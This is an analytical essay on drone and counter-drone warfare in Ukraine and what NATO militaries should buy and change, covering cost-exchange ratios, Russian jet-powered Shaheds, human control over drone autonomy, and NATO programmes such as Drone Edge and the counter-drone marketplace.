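The cost to Ukraine depends on the weapon. An American AIM-120 missile costs over $1 million, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Molloy prices an interceptor drone at $1,000 to $5,000 in 2026. The cost-exchange ratio in the table is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's.

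| For each Shahed that arrives | With $1 million missiles | With interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost (five Shaheds) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Defender's cost (four interceptions) | $4 million | $4,000 to $20,000 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 40 | 0.04 to 0.2 |

The table optimistically assumes that every interceptor hits, but Ukraine could use five of the most expensive interceptor drones for each Shahed it destroyed before its spending matched Russia's. The missile column is a worst case, since even in 2022 Ukraine was also using machine guns, rifles and jamming.

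The sums also omit the radars, microphones and crews that any interception needs, which may cost far more than the interceptors. But they also leave out the damage that a successful interception prevents. Kunertova notes that in 2022 the Shaheds that got through, together with cruise missiles, destroyed a third of Ukraine's electrical grid within a week. Firing a $1 million missile at a drone can be worthwhile if it saves a power station, but not if it leaves the defender with nothing to fire at the next cruise missile.

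Newer estimates put the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $80,000, and by May 2026 Ukraine was intercepting 92 percent of Shahed-type drones. At that rate, even if a Shahed cost only $20,000, Russia would spend $250,000 for each one that got through. Kunertova asked in 2023 for defences that were cheaper than their targets, and interceptor drones are cheaper than Shaheds. On purchase price alone, the defender now has the advantage against ordinary Shaheds.

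In the autumn of 2025, Russia responded by fitting Shaheds with rear-view cameras, because interceptors were approaching unseen from behind. It then turned increasingly to jet engines, which cost roughly ten times as much as the usual piston engines but at least double the drone's speed, so many interceptors can't catch up.

Ukraine's results against the jets have been uneven since early summer, when nearly half got through. By 30 September Ukraine's air force was reporting a record 84 percent shot down or jammed, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). But a third evaded interception in October, according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted 2,688 jets intercepted that month (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*,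 2026), which implies that more than 1,300 got past. The 80 percent that Fenbert reported in December was better than October's rate but below the September record.

In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of Russia's jet drones and neutralised 91 percent of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. It failed to stop 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. These figures imply that jets made up nearly 60 percent of the launches, so Russia was no longer reserving them for special attacks.

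A jet drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through as the other drones. If both kinds do the same damage, the jet is the better buy as long as it costs less than about two and a half times as much. This is only a rough guide, because the other drones include cheap decoys, which Russia sends to waste the defenders' ammunition. But it shows how an attacker can gain from a more expensive drone.

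Kunertova's claim was right about missiles but is now too broad. Cost favours the defender when a cheap interceptor can catch the drone, and may favour the attacker again when it can't. Meduza expects defences to make drone attacks much more expensive without defeating them, as drones get better engines and navigation and become more like the cruise missiles they undercut on price.

### How much do the drones decide for themselves?

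Kunertova wrote in April 2025 that AI had only a limited role on the battlefield and had proved far more useful at headquarters. The drones she described could recognise a target and lock on to it, but a person still had to confirm it.

Kunertova is cautious about AI for several reasons. War changes too quickly to supply the stable, reliable data needed to train AI systems. Recognition software finds patterns in images without understanding the situation, and an enemy could deliberately mislead it by making tiny changes to an image. Operators may also trust a machine despite its mistakes, or become so suspicious that they ignore it when it is right. Psychologists call the first of these automation bias, though Kunertova uses the term for both.

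Evidence from 2026 supports what Kunertova says about decisions. In February Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI mainly sped up analysis and helped with navigation and the final approach, while people kept control of lethal decisions. Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically flew three to eight drones together, far fewer than the hundreds that writers on drone swarms imagine. An interceptor pilot told Molloy that every manufacturer was working on fully autonomous interceptors "but they are not there yet". In July Meduza reported that every drone still needed at least one human operator.

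AI now does more to guide drones than the word "limited" suggests. Computer vision has become a standard way to counter jamming, and some interceptors have modules that home in on Shaheds automatically. Training data is also less scarce. Swarmer trained its software on more than 82,000 combat missions, although a large archive may not help much when the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. Automatic targeting is probably easier in the air, where few other objects look like a Shahed and a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian than one on the ground.

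Kunertova also asked when a human must decide. She distinguished an operator who makes the decision for the machine (in the loop) from one who supervises it (on the loop) and one who can only watch (out of the loop). After AI identifies a target, the operator may have only a few seconds to decide whether to strike.

Onboard guidance makes her question harder because the operator's role can change during a single flight. The pilot is in the loop when selecting the target. Once the computer takes over and jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian steps into view or the target turns out to be a friendly vehicle. A rule that a human must approve each target would permit such an attack, but a rule that a human must be able to stop each attack would forbid it under jamming, the very condition engineers designed the guidance to handle.

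## What should European and NATO militaries buy and change?

Kunertova's main advice to Western militaries is to own many kinds of drone for different jobs, which she calls drone diversity. This advice follows from her argument in the 2023 Bulletin article that different drones have different military effects. In *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries*, written for ETH Zurich, she says Europeans spent two decades buying armed drones "for the conflicts of yesterday", namely overseas counterterrorism against enemies with little air defence.

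In the 2025 paper, Kunertova counts fifteen European countries with large, long-endurance drones. Eight rely on versions of the American MQ-9 Reaper and the rest on Israeli or Turkish models. The Eurodrone, meant as a European equivalent of the Reaper, was still not in service. Before February 2022, only Britain and France had large drones that could launch missiles. The TB2's early success in Ukraine then led Poland, Romania, Albania and Kosovo to buy large armed drones, and Germany, Spain and the Netherlands to arm those they had. Drones of this kind soon proved too vulnerable in Ukraine.

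Drone diversity still includes large drones. Canada is spending almost $2 billion on eleven MQ-9Bs. The same money would buy about four million FPV drones at $500 each, but they couldn't patrol the Arctic coast. NATO's five Phoenix surveillance drones can fly from Sicily to northern Finland and back in one sortie of up to 30 hours. Kunertova objects to spending limited money on a few "exquisite" machines while the infantry has no small armed drones. She doesn't say how a defence ministry should divide its budget between large and small drones.

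### Why "cheap, fast, and many" is hard

Western armies want their new drones "cheap, fast, and many", but Kunertova warns that it is difficult to get all three at once, partly because of security. The easiest way to get a lot of cheap drones quickly is to buy Chinese, since the Chinese company DJI has dominated the consumer market for over a decade. The United States banned its forces from buying Chinese drones in 2018, and the Pentagon now keeps a list of commercial drones that have passed security and airworthiness checks. Drones from the companies on that list usually cost more.

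Buying drones in quantity also conflicts with keeping them up to date. A large order lowers the price of each drone, but the model may be out of date before the army has learned to use it. The problem is worse for software. Ukrainian drones need new software about every two weeks, but Kunertova says that Western defence ministries can take more than a year to adopt an update. Innovation agencies, which governments set up to bring in commercial technology, can cut that to three months. Against an enemy that adapted every two weeks, an army that updated its drones once a year would fall 26 rounds behind, and one that updated them every three months would fall about six behind. No NATO army faces that pace in peacetime, so the delay does little visible harm until a war starts.

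Kunertova recommends treating the hardware as disposable and putting more research money into software. She also suggests flexible contracts, budgets that can respond to events, and letting commanders buy some equipment themselves.

Kunertova warns that faster buying can leave militaries with unsafe products. Companies that depend on venture capital are under pressure to make a profit, and may rush development and skip rigorous testing. She wants procurement agencies to catch firms that promise what they can't deliver. Ukrainian units took up drones quickly in the first year of the war but struggled to connect commercial models to military systems.

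That last problem also applies to her own advice. If commanders buy for themselves, they will probably buy different things, and NATO exercises have already shown how hard it is to standardise training when allies own such varied drones. Having several incompatible models for the same job is mostly a nuisance, although it helps to have different drones for different jobs. Common technical standards could partly solve this. For counter-drone systems, NATO has been adopting SAPIENT, a British protocol that lets different sensors feed into one picture. Commanders could then have some freedom to choose, as long as what they buy meets the standard.

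### Relying on private companies

Many of the services that make drones useful in Ukraine belong to private companies, which can restrict or withdraw them during a war. Kunertova's main example is Starlink. Thousands of its terminals connected Ukrainian troops and helped guide drone strikes, but SpaceX's leadership did not allow Ukraine to use the network over Crimea. Several NATO members also had to pay SpaceX to keep Ukraine's service going. Company decisions can also help Ukraine, as when Google turned off live traffic features on its maps after realising that they could show Russia where Ukrainian forces were.

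Kunertova proposes three rules. Governments should settle the chain of command so that a supplier can't interfere with an operation. They should set out how to protect company staff who support military operations, whom she calls "tech mercenaries", and apply the laws of war to their work. They should also regulate the sale and local use of products such as satellite imagery, to protect allies.

The first rule is the most important and the hardest to enforce. A contract can forbid a company to cut off its service, but no court will restore the connection in the middle of an attack. SpaceX has since shown its power over both sides by cutting off Russian forces in February 2026 and hampering Ukrainian interceptor crews in November. A backup network would protect an army better than a contract clause, but she doesn't include one in her rules.

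### Who should fly the drones, and who should stop them?

When Kunertova wrote her 2025 paper, Western armies were split over whether drones needed a branch of their own. US Army leaders were sceptical and expected every formation to fly drones and defend itself against them. Germany was considering a dedicated branch within its army. Ukraine already had both a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and drone units in its brigades.

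Kunertova doesn't choose between the models, but she says restructuring should be incremental if it is to last. In a separate branch, specialists can train pilots and collect lessons from the whole front. But an infantry company that must ask another branch for a drone loses the immediate view from above that made small drones so useful. Russia's experience suggests that an army can have both. Its elite Rubicon teams attack Ukrainian supply lines and also train ordinary drone units, according to the Atlantic Council.

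It is less clear who should be in charge of stopping enemy drones. Air forces traditionally control the sky, but small drones fly in the low airspace called the air littoral, and armies were the first to react to them. Kunertova describes the immediate dilemma as "who controls air superiority and who manages air defence". Her ETH Zurich article adds that drones are crowding the airspace below three kilometres, which many other aircraft also use. If an army fires at everything low and slow, it may hit its own helicopters, but the air force doesn't have enough fighters to guard every battalion.

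NATO hadn't settled the matter by late 2026. Its land command was building a counter-drone system for the eastern border, while the top US Air Force officer in Europe was implementing a new NATO air defence plan (Altman 2026, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*). The two may work well together, but only if somebody has the authority to decide who shoots at what.

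Drones take over some dangerous work, but Kunertova points out that they still need operators, technicians, data analysts, software engineers and troops to protect them all. She also expects soldiers at every level to need counter-drone training. She thinks a country can't have a real technological edge without investing in these skills.

### Nineteen drones over Poland

In September 2025, 19 drones entered Polish territory, according to Agence Europe's *Allies step up protection of their territory against drones*. Dutch F-35 fighters shot down several of them. In RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, Justin Bronk says the fighters probably used million-dollar AIM-120 missiles. Some of the targets may have been cheap Gerbera decoys.

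The incursion supported Kunertova's assessment, published five months earlier, that building drone defences in Europe was "urgent yet complicated". The U.S. Army concluded that traditional air defence was too costly and too slow for the volume of drones crossing the Polish and Romanian borders. Its command in Europe urgently requested a cheap, mobile defence.

Within days of the first incursion, an American team was in the region looking for a counter-drone system already proven in combat. By mid-November, 20 Polish, Romanian and American students were taking a 20-day course near Lipa in Poland, according to the U.S. Army (2026). Most had no military experience with drones. The students finished by destroying a jet-powered drone in a live-fire demonstration, and the course qualified them to train others.

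That was about two months after the incursion, less than the three months Kunertova says even a software update takes through an innovation agency. But the army was buying a finished product that others had already tested in war. The case shows that a Western military can buy quickly when it is alarmed enough, but not that it can keep the product up to date.

### Drone Edge and the marketplace

NATO made its largest commitment, called Drone Edge, at the Ankara summit in July 2026. The allies promised to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities within five years and to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027 (NATO, 2026). In her 2025 paper, Kunertova had complained that the main American and British drone programmes concentrated on attack and neglected defence, whereas Drone Edge strongly favours defence. The training promise is welcome but hard to judge,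 because most Western forces had no dedicated small-drone units to begin with, and even a fivefold increase may leave them with few operators.

The marketplace that followed on 5 November is the closest thing yet to the fast procurement Kunertova asked for. It is a catalogue of counter-drone systems, run by NATO's communications agency. At the launch it held 16 systems from five companies, all already in use in allied countries and Ukraine, according to Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*. The agency matches them to four standard tasks:

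- protecting a small site such as a command post
- protecting an area up to 3 kilometres across, such as an airbase
- watching and defending a 20-kilometre stretch of border
- protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long while it moves at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

The process saves time because NATO negotiates the terms in advance through framework contracts, so a member can order from the catalogue without running its own tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). The contracts run for 18 months, and NATO plans regular competitions to bring in newer technology. It has also set aside €3.1 million for further testing.

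This addresses Kunertova's worry about unsafe products fairly well, since a system has to pass its tests before anyone can order it. Whether it solves the software problem will depend on how quickly suppliers must update what they have sold, and testing could delay those updates. A range in Latvia planned five test events in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO accelerates counter drone testing and capacity*. If a supplier had to wait for the next event before releasing an update, the update would arrive far too late for the front in Ukraine.

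### The eastern border in 2027

NATO's Allied Land Command aims to have a first counter-drone capability along the eastern border in 2027 (Adamowski, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, Defense News, 2026). The plan, now called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, predates the incursion into Poland. The US Army's commander in Europe announced it in July 2025 as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, with a focus on ground-based weapons (*How the US Army NATO are creating a new eastern flank deterrence*, Army Times, 2025).

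*NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Latvia, are in the first group. The main idea is a common platform that would let countries with different equipment share warnings and see the same picture. A jet-powered drone at full speed covers more than 80 kilometres in ten minutes, so a warning that takes ten minutes to cross a border may arrive after the drone has hit its target.

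This is in effect the connected network that Kunertova praised in Ukraine, spread across several countries. The land command has completed a development milestone for the platform, and Latvia hosted trials in October. But "initial capability" means a first working version, and individual sites in Latvia still had no deployment dates. The European Union also has a 2027 target for its own "drone wall". According to TRT World's *Rutte*, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, denies that the two efforts duplicate each other, saying that NATO handles military capabilities while the EU contributes industry and money.

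### A squadron of armed trainers

Bronk would rather send aircraft. In the same RUSI article, from September 2026, he proposes a multinational NATO squadron dedicated solely to intercepting drones, using armed jet trainers instead of fighters. Fighters were still doing this work a year after the Polish incursion. Romanian F-16s shot down at least three drones in July, a Spanish F/A-18 another in August, and Italian Eurofighters one over Lithuania in September.

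Bronk argues that this can't go on, and points to Ukraine, whose F-16s have destroyed well over 1,000 one-way attack drones. These missions have worn out the airframes and left the force short of missiles. A trainer is much cheaper to fly, and its second seat lets one crew member search for a small black drone with a thermal camera while the other flies with night-vision goggles. Bronk insists that the aircraft must be able to catch jet-powered drones at night, in poor weather and under satellite jamming, because otherwise Russia would send its drones in those conditions.

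The squadron's great advantage is its reach. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, so covering it with the marketplace's 20-kilometre systems would take 67 of them, while a few aircraft could patrol a long stretch from one base. The crews would still need someone on the ground to detect the drones and guide the aircraft close to them. One squadron would also be far too small for a war, since Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes around 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month.

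Bronk's proposal therefore works best as a peacetime complement to the ground systems, and is compatible with Kunertova's call for varied defences. But he disagrees that every unit can do everything, because he thinks night interception takes constant practice and that flying instructors or reservists couldn't keep up the skill as a second job.

### Would NATO fight the same kind of war?

A common objection to applying lessons from Ukraine to NATO is that the alliance would fight differently. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has won control of the air, which is partly why both rely heavily on drones. NATO has far more combat aircraft and would try to destroy Russia's air defences early. Bronk calls its fast jets and their missiles "arguably the most critical capability set" for deterring a direct attack. Cutting them to pay for FPV drones might bring about the kind of war NATO most wants to avoid.

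Kunertova accepts much of this. She writes in the 2025 paper that drones can't replace squadrons of crewed aircraft. The drone diversity she recommends is also a reasonable hedge, since nobody knows in advance who will control the air. If NATO does, its large drones become useful again, as the TB2 was for Azerbaijan. Its troops will badly need small drones if it doesn't, and they will need them either way if Zagorodnyuk is right about the lowest layer of air.

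The objection is much stronger against copying Ukraine's attacks than against copying its defences, because NATO can choose how it would attack but not what Russia sends across the border. The drones over Poland arrived when NATO wasn't at war, and its air superiority didn't make them any cheaper to shoot down, so it makes sense that Drone Edge puts its money into defence first. NATO has less reason to stockpile FPV drones, which could be obsolete by the time a war began. Factories that can start production quickly would probably be a better use of the money.

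### Can NATO buy what Ukraine has?

Another objection is that Ukraine's success comes from a society at war. The Irregular Warfare Center traces Ukraine's adaptation to the soldiers and civilian volunteers who mobilised after Russia's first invasion in 2014, which gave them eight years of practice before the full-scale war. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who studied Ukraine's drone forces for the London School of Economics, argue that the "crew" of people behind the drones deserve attention. Kunertova's own emphasis on ingenuity strengthens the objection, because NATO militaries can't buy ingenuity.

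A state can organise much of this from above. Russia caught up in 2025 largely through money, manpower and elite units like Rubicon, without a volunteer movement like Ukraine's leading the way. The course in Poland also suggests that people with no drone experience can learn to use a good system in weeks.

Russia did have a war to learn from, and that is much harder to replace. Ukrainian engineers find out within days whether a change works, because the enemy is trying to defeat it. They can also accept failures that a peacetime army flying over its own towns cannot. NATO is gaining some of this experience by inviting Ukrainian firms to its test ranges and buying equipment that has survived at the front, but this makes the alliance depend on Ukraine for its lessons. Matlack and colleagues conclude that NATO countries can't learn those lessons if they concede to Russia's strategic goals.

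Borrowed equipment also goes out of date, so NATO needs regular practice against an opponent that is trying to win. The 2025 exercise in Estonia, which included Ukrainian drone specialists, is probably the best model. Repeating it every few months, with new software on both sides, would cost very little compared with $40 billion.
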